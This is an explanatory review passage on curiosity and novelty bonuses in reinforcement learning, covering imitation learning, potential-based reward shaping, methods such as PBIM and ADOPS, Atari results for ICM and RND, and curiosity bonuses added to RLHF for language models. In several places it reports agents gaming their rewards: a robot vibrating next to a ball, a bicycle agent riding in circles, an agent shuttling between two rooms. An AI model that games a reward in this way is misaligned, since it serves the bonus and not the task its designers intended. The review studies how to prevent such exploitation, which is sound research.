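A simple agent with the learned bonus solved ten new grids much faster than one with a count-based novelty bonus. An agent without a bonus soon settled on waiting forever. The task reward and the demonstrator's habits both steer exploration here, and neither depends on every unfamiliar state being worth visiting. The method needs recordings of good exploration, which Hussenot and colleagues say are costly to collect for larger problems. An expert who goes straight to the right key would show the agent much less about how to search.

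They also divide the bonus by the square root of the number of training steps, which reduces it to a hundredth of its original size after 10,000 steps. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an intrinsic reward that doesn't fade may pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. ILDE's curiosity reward doesn't fade in this way, because λ stays constant and GIRIL's model is frozen.

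### Paying once for each new way of moving

A curiosity reward can also apply to a whole way of behaving. *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, extrinsic behavioural curiosity (EBC), that trains a collection of policies for one robot. The robot could then, for example, switch to another way of walking if a motor failed. EBC stores the policies in an archive of 2,500 cells, each for a different combination of how much of the time each foot touches the ground.

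If an attempt belongs in an empty cell, EBC adds 2 to the imitation reward at every step of that attempt. Once a policy fills the cell, the bonus for that cell falls to zero. So a robot, unlike a GIRIL agent, can't keep earning the bonus by repeating the same strange walk.

An earlier method from an overlapping team, described in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), gave a bonus however often the agent had already visited a cell. The bonus was 1/(1 + p), where p is the cell's share of all visits so far. It was meant to keep encouraging rare behaviours, but it barely distinguishes between cells when p is small. A cell the agent has never visited gets 1, and one that accounts for a tenth of all visits still gets 0.91.

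EBC connects novelty to the task in two ways. The designers choose what counts as a different behaviour, so a new arm movement earns no curiosity reward unless it changes how the feet touch the ground. The task reward then determines which policy stays in each cell. In preliminary experiments, Wan and colleagues used the learned imitation rewards for this instead, but performance dropped significantly. EBC therefore uses more information about the task than an agent that learns from recordings alone.

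With four demonstrations on a simulated humanoid, adding EBC to GAIL increased the share of filled cells from 82 to 98 per cent and nearly tripled the total score of the policies in the archive. But the best single policy's score fell from 6,278 to 5,140. Across three robots and three imitation methods, the best score fell in five of nine comparisons. Wan and colleagues say this is because finding good policies for so many cells takes longer.

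They also trained agents with GIRIL's reward on the same robots. GIRIL's best humanoid policy scored 6,992, higher than GAIL's. On the two-legged Walker2d, its best policy scored 1,139, compared with GAIL's 4,031, and GIRIL filled only a quarter of the archive.

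## Curiosity added to a task reward, in games and language models

Most agents in the imitation experiments had to work out the task from recordings. If designers can score the task directly, they can train the agent on that score and add curiosity as a bonus, mainly to help the agent find its first rewards. Kayal and colleagues give the usual formula:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

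β is a weight that the designers choose. The agent maximises the sum, and the policy with the highest sum may do badly at the task.

### A side room worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, which ends the episode, and a weighted curiosity bonus of 0.05 for each step it spends in a side room next to the exit. If the bonus never fades, every 20 steps in the room earn the agent as much as finishing would, so without a time limit the best policy never finishes. This is still true with a discount factor γ of 0.99, where staying forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 and finishing immediately is worth 1.

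A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because it would find the side room policy more reliably. Designers can lower β until finishing is worth more, as they could with the television in the maze. But Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that a smaller weight may make the bonus less useful for exploring, and doesn't in general guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

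A fading bonus does less harm. If the agent gets a bonus of 0.05/n for its nth step in the room, all the bonuses it can still get there from that step on are worth at most 5/n. From the sixth step on, that is less than the reward of 1 for finishing, so the best policy soon leaves the room.

The harm is also limited if the bonuses in an episode are never negative and never total more than B. The policy that maximizes the sum of task reward and bonuses then loses at most B of task reward compared with the best policy for the task. If it lost more, switching to the best policy for the task would raise the sum. In the side room, B is 5, which is more than the reward for the whole task, so the limit offers no protection.

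### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Designers met this problem long before curiosity rewards became popular, when they used reward shaping, which adds hand-written rewards to guide an agent. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) collects some of the failures. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. An agent rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived.

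Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and vice versa. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, may lead to a worse policy unless the designers know more about the environment.

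With γ at 1, F is just the change in potential. For an agent that goes from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, the added rewards are

(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + (Φ₁ − Φ₃) = 0

so a loop earns nothing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, works this through for a bicycle. Each step costs 1 and the goal pays 100. If the designers add 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forwards and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can earn more than 100 by repeating them. If they instead use potentials that rise by 3 per step towards the goal, the step back also loses 3. The pair then earns 2 − 4 = −2, exactly what it cost before the designers added anything.

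With γ below 1, the added rewards on a long path still cancel, except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the agent's current state. The agent's choice of action doesn't affect this term, so the best action stays the same. If an episode stops after N steps, a second term remains, γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent could increase by ending in a state with a high potential. Forbes and colleagues describe the standard fix, which is to set the potential to 0 at the end of every episode.

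A curiosity bonus doesn't have this form. ICM's reward is never negative, so going round a loop gives a positive total as long as the forward model makes any error there. With potentials, the agent would lose on leaving a room what it gained on entering. The bonus also depends on everything the model has trained on so far. The same corner may give 0.125 on one visit and 0.0025 on a later one, which a fixed number for each state can't produce. A survey, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), warns that intrinsic rewards may change which policy is optimal.

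### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes and colleagues convert a curiosity bonus into a potential-based one with a method called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, and then loses all of them. If the bonuses were F₀, F₁ and so on up to F_(T−1), and the last step comes at time T, the deduction is

F₀/γᵀ + F₁/γᵀ⁻¹ + … + F_(T−1)/γ

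With γ at 1, an agent that spends 100 steps in the side room earns 5 and then loses 5. Finishing still earns 1, so the best policy finishes. A late deduction counts for less in a discounted return, and the divisions by γ correct for this. The proof requires that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. ICM and RND meet this condition, but rewards for "empowerment" do not, because they depend on how much the agent's future actions could achieve.

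The converted bonus cancels out over a whole episode, so it can help only while the agent hasn't yet learned to expect the deduction. Forbes and colleagues see this delay as an advantage, because the agent follows the bonuses early in training and later learns to ignore them. They add that in an easy environment the agent may learn to ignore the bonuses before it has solved the task, which slows training.

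Because the large deduction always comes at the end of an episode, the agent may at first learn that the places it reaches late are bad, even though those are often the places worth exploring. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from the bonus at each step, so that the final deduction is zero on average.

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is how many times the agent has visited the state in that episode. The table gives the average episode length at the end of training, so lower is better and values near 640 mean failure.

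| Training reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| With ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| With PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| With normalised PBIM | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

In the two harder settings, agents needed a bonus to learn the task at all, and they learned shorter routes with normalised PBIM than with the ordinary bonus. With the largest bonus, normalised PBIM also needed only 1.26 million training steps, compared with 6.07 million for the ordinary bonus. PBIM without normalisation failed in both settings, although it has the same theoretical guarantee. The guarantee concerns which policy is best and implies little about whether an agent will find it.

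In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal that it could easily find without a bonus. With an RND bonus, it never learned to reach the goal. When normalised PBIM was used to convert the bonus, the agent did as well as one with no bonus, but no better.

The deduction becomes enormous in long episodes. With γ at 0.99 and a bonus of 0.05 per step, it is about 8.7 after 100 steps and about 116,000 after 1,000. A single deduction that large can outweigh everything else the agent has learned.

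### What a bonus adds in Atari games

The evidence that bonuses help in larger games is mixed. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse task rewards, adding the curiosity reward with an untuned weight of 0.01. They trained three agents per game for 100 million frames.

The bonus raised the average score in four of the five games. In Montezuma's Revenge it rose from 1,783 to 2,505 and in Gravitar from 999 to 1,165. In Venture it rose from 0 to 416, but the reported standard error was also 416, which is consistent with one successful run and two that scored nothing. In Private Eye the score fell from 5,020 to 3,037. Burda and colleagues write in the appendix that they saw no large difference overall.

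The RND experiments used a more careful way of adding the two rewards. PPO relies on a network that estimates the agent's future return, and Burda and colleagues gave this network two outputs, one for the task reward and one for the novelty reward. Because a return is a sum, the agent can simply add the two estimates:

V = V_task + V_novelty

With separate estimates, the novelty return could continue after a game over while the task return stopped, and each return could have its own discount factor, γ. Raising γ for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the scores in Montezuma's Revenge. At 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its value, compared with less than 1 per cent at 0.99. Raising γ for the novelty reward as well made the results worse. Separating the estimates had no benefit by itself, however. When both returns stopped at a game over, a single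 estimate did slightly better.

Burda and colleagues then compared RND with a bonus for a forward model's prediction error, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table shows average scores at the end of training on six games where points are hard to find.

| Game | Task reward only | With prediction error | With RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
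| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The prediction-error bonus raised the score only in Venture. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with that bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the forward model couldn't predict whether an agent near a doorway would cross it on the next step. Like the side room, the doorway gave a bonus that never faded, and the agent scored lower than one with no bonus.

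RND avoided that trap, but it didn't help with decisions whose benefits come much later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the final two doors, leaving easier doors shut even though opening them brings points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

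Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) reached a more negative conclusion in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, so that only the bonus differed. According to Kayal and colleagues, these included ICM and RND. None of the recent bonuses significantly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On games where exploration is easy, the bonuses could lower the score, sometimes below that of an agent that explores only through occasional random actions.

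The two sets of results may differ because of the learning algorithm. The RND agents used PPO, and most of them trained for about 2 billion frames. If so, a bonus can work very well in one training setup but not reliably help in another. Worse results on easy games are to be expected, since the bonus adds a second goal to a task the agent could already learn.

### Protecting the task reward in a long game

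Montezuma's Revenge is a hard test for methods that protect the task reward, because agents need a bonus to make progress and the episodes are very long. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted RND's bonus with PBIM, and the agent never scored a point. They ran each version only once, but they traced the failure to the exploding deduction at the end of the episode.

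They also tried deducting each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end. The shortest delay, one step, worked best. With that delay, the agent would earn 0.05 for entering the side room and lose about 0.0005 on each later step, so it gains only by moving somewhere more novel. This method avoids the explosion, but the agents still scored significantly lower than with plain RND.

A simpler method called PIES reduces the weight of the bonus to zero during training, in this case by the halfway point. After that, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the policy that earns the most reward is also the best one for the task. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can preserve the best policy or let the agent make good use of the bonus, but that doing both is difficult.

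Their method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when the bonus would change the agent's preferences. It uses separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus, as RND does. Suppose that under its current policy an agent expects a task reward of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Stepping into a side room would bring a task reward of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.5, for a total of 1.3. The step is worse for the task but better in total, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.3, which brings the total just below 1.0. If a step is at least as good for the task as the current policy, ADOPS never lowers the step's bonus, and raises it if the total would otherwise be too low.

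The agent can therefore keep earning a bonus throughout training, as long as the bonus doesn't favour an action that is worse for the task. Forbes and colleagues prove that this restriction preserves the best policy, assuming the estimates are accurate and training settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

The estimates are poor early in training, so another version phases in the correction. This version scored higher than plain RND over 20 runs per method. If the two methods were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. This is modest evidence, since Forbes and colleagues tried three versions in a single game.

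Designers can also keep the form of the bonus and constrain the policy. For example, they can require the agent to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. In the side room example, that reward is 1, so an agent that never finishes breaks the constraint. An algorithm could multiply the task reward by 1 + k and raise k while the agent falls short. Once k is above 4, finishing earns more than the 5 from the side room. Before any agent has reached the goal, the best known task reward is 0, so the constraint leaves the agent free to explore.

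In 2022, Chen and colleagues used constrained optimisation in a method called EIPO. Forbes and colleagues write that EIPO automatically lowers the weight of the bonus when exploration is unnecessary and raises it when the agent needs to explore. They object that it offers no proof that the best policy stays the same, and that it needs extra networks and computation.

### Novelty in text

In language models, a bonus serves a different purpose. Many developers train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This usually makes its answers to the same question more alike, which is a drawback when writing stories or generating varied data.

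*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus based on ICM to the task reward. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. The task reward is the reward model's score for the finished answer, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model before RLHF.

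The method measures novelty with a frozen copy of that earlier model. The copy turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small encoder turns these into features. A forward model then takes the new token and the features of the text before it, and predicts the features of the text with the token added. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, but it is zero whenever the language model chose its most likely token, so only about 20 per cent of tokens can receive a bonus.

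Text generation does not have the noisy-television problem in the usual sense, because adding a known token to a known text always gives the same result. Any prediction error arises because the forward model has had too little training or is too small.

The module has no inverse model, unlike the original ICM, and its encoder trains on the forward model's error. This is risky because an encoder trained this way on images of a moving dot mapped every image to the same point. Sun and colleagues also subtract the average bonus from each bonus, which makes some bonuses negative and should reduce the incentive to collect more of them by writing longer answers.

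They tested four small models on summarising texts and following instructions. The models wrote ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts. The table gives results for summaries. Diversity is the proportion of distinct word sequences in the ten answers. The number in brackets is the reward model's score, which is comparable only within a row.

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF | RLHF with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
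| Gemma-2B | 0.404 (−0.52) | 0.213 (0.90) | 0.284 (0.95) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.358 (0.62) | 0.118 (2.02) | 0.136 (2.02) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 (−0.31) | 0.172 (1.14) | 0.242 (1.17) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 (2.32) | 0.228 (3.33) | 0.292 (3.49) |

The curiosity reward made the summaries more varied without lowering the score, but it recovered only part of the diversity lost during RLHF, from about 8 per cent for Gemma-7B to 51 per cent for the larger Llama model. On instruction following, diversity also rose for all four models, while the score rose for two and fell very slightly for the other two.

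A high score from the reward model is weak evidence of quality, because the models were trained to maximise that score. Results on a separate benchmark, MT-Bench, are more convincing. GPT-4's average grades for the answers were higher with curiosity for all four models, by 0.10 to 0.47 points out of 10.

When Sun and colleagues made every token eligible for the bonus, Gemma-2B's score on summaries fell from 0.95 to 0.88, slightly below plain RLHF, and its summaries were no more varied than before. Quality on instructions also fell significantly. The rule about the most likely token therefore protects the task reward by limiting where the agent can earn a bonus.

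That rule may also explain part of the gain. Any positive reward for less likely tokens should make a model's answers more varied, even if the reward doesn't measure novelty. A control that replaces the prediction errors with random numbers, like the one Pathak and colleagues ran in Doom, would show how much the forward model contributes.

### When varied answers count as curiosity

Other methods base the bonus on the language model's own probabilities. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), from 2025, uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely the answer is under those probabilities, so an unusual answer gets a larger bonus than a routine one. An answer has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave each token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave each token 0.1.

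When the task reward is a check of the final answer, such as 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 otherwise, the harm from a bonus like this is easy to limit. If the bonus for each answer is between 0 and 0.1, the policy that maximises the total reward is at most 10 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate policy. The bonus can still favour a less accurate model. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time and always earns the full bonus averages 0.95, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time and earns no bonus averages 0.90.

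In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) argue that a bonus like CDE's isn't curiosity, because perplexity measures how varied a model's output is, whereas curiosity concerns how the world responds to the agent's actions. They make the same objection to sampling more randomly and to generating many answers and keeping the best. In each case, the model draws differently from a fixed set of probabilities and learns nothing about its environment.

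They reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions:

- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
- The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context, the text it can currently see.

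Their example is an agent that studies a new material. An agent that only samples produces many hypotheses, tests them in any order, and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each one predicts, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them.

One objection is that language models already learn from their context, so their predictions improve as they see more results. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this as a partial case, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the context is full. Reinforcement learning changes the model permanently, but it normally happens before the model begins the task.

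The argument is partly about terminology. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output is useful, for example to escape a poor solution, so a method could fail their test and still raise accuracy. But the distinction affects what to expect from a bonus. Sun and colleagues' forward model predicts features of text that the language model has just written, so at most it can teach the language model to write differently. The second condition would also exclude the frozen models of CDIL and GIRIL.

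Researchers can test the third condition by giving an agent a choice between two actions that are about equally good for the task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and that preference should disappear when the researchers remove the curiosity reward. The same test would help with game-playing agents, since it doesn't depend on the score.

A few language-model systems come close to meeting the conditions. WorldLLM, which has no task reward, keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them after each observation, and looks for events that the hypotheses predict badly. In WorldLLM, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, which was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery has a language model estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change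 in that estimate to decide what to investigate next.

Amayuelas and colleagues describe how to weigh a curiosity reward against the agent's task as an open problem, especially for agents that act by writing text and using software tools.
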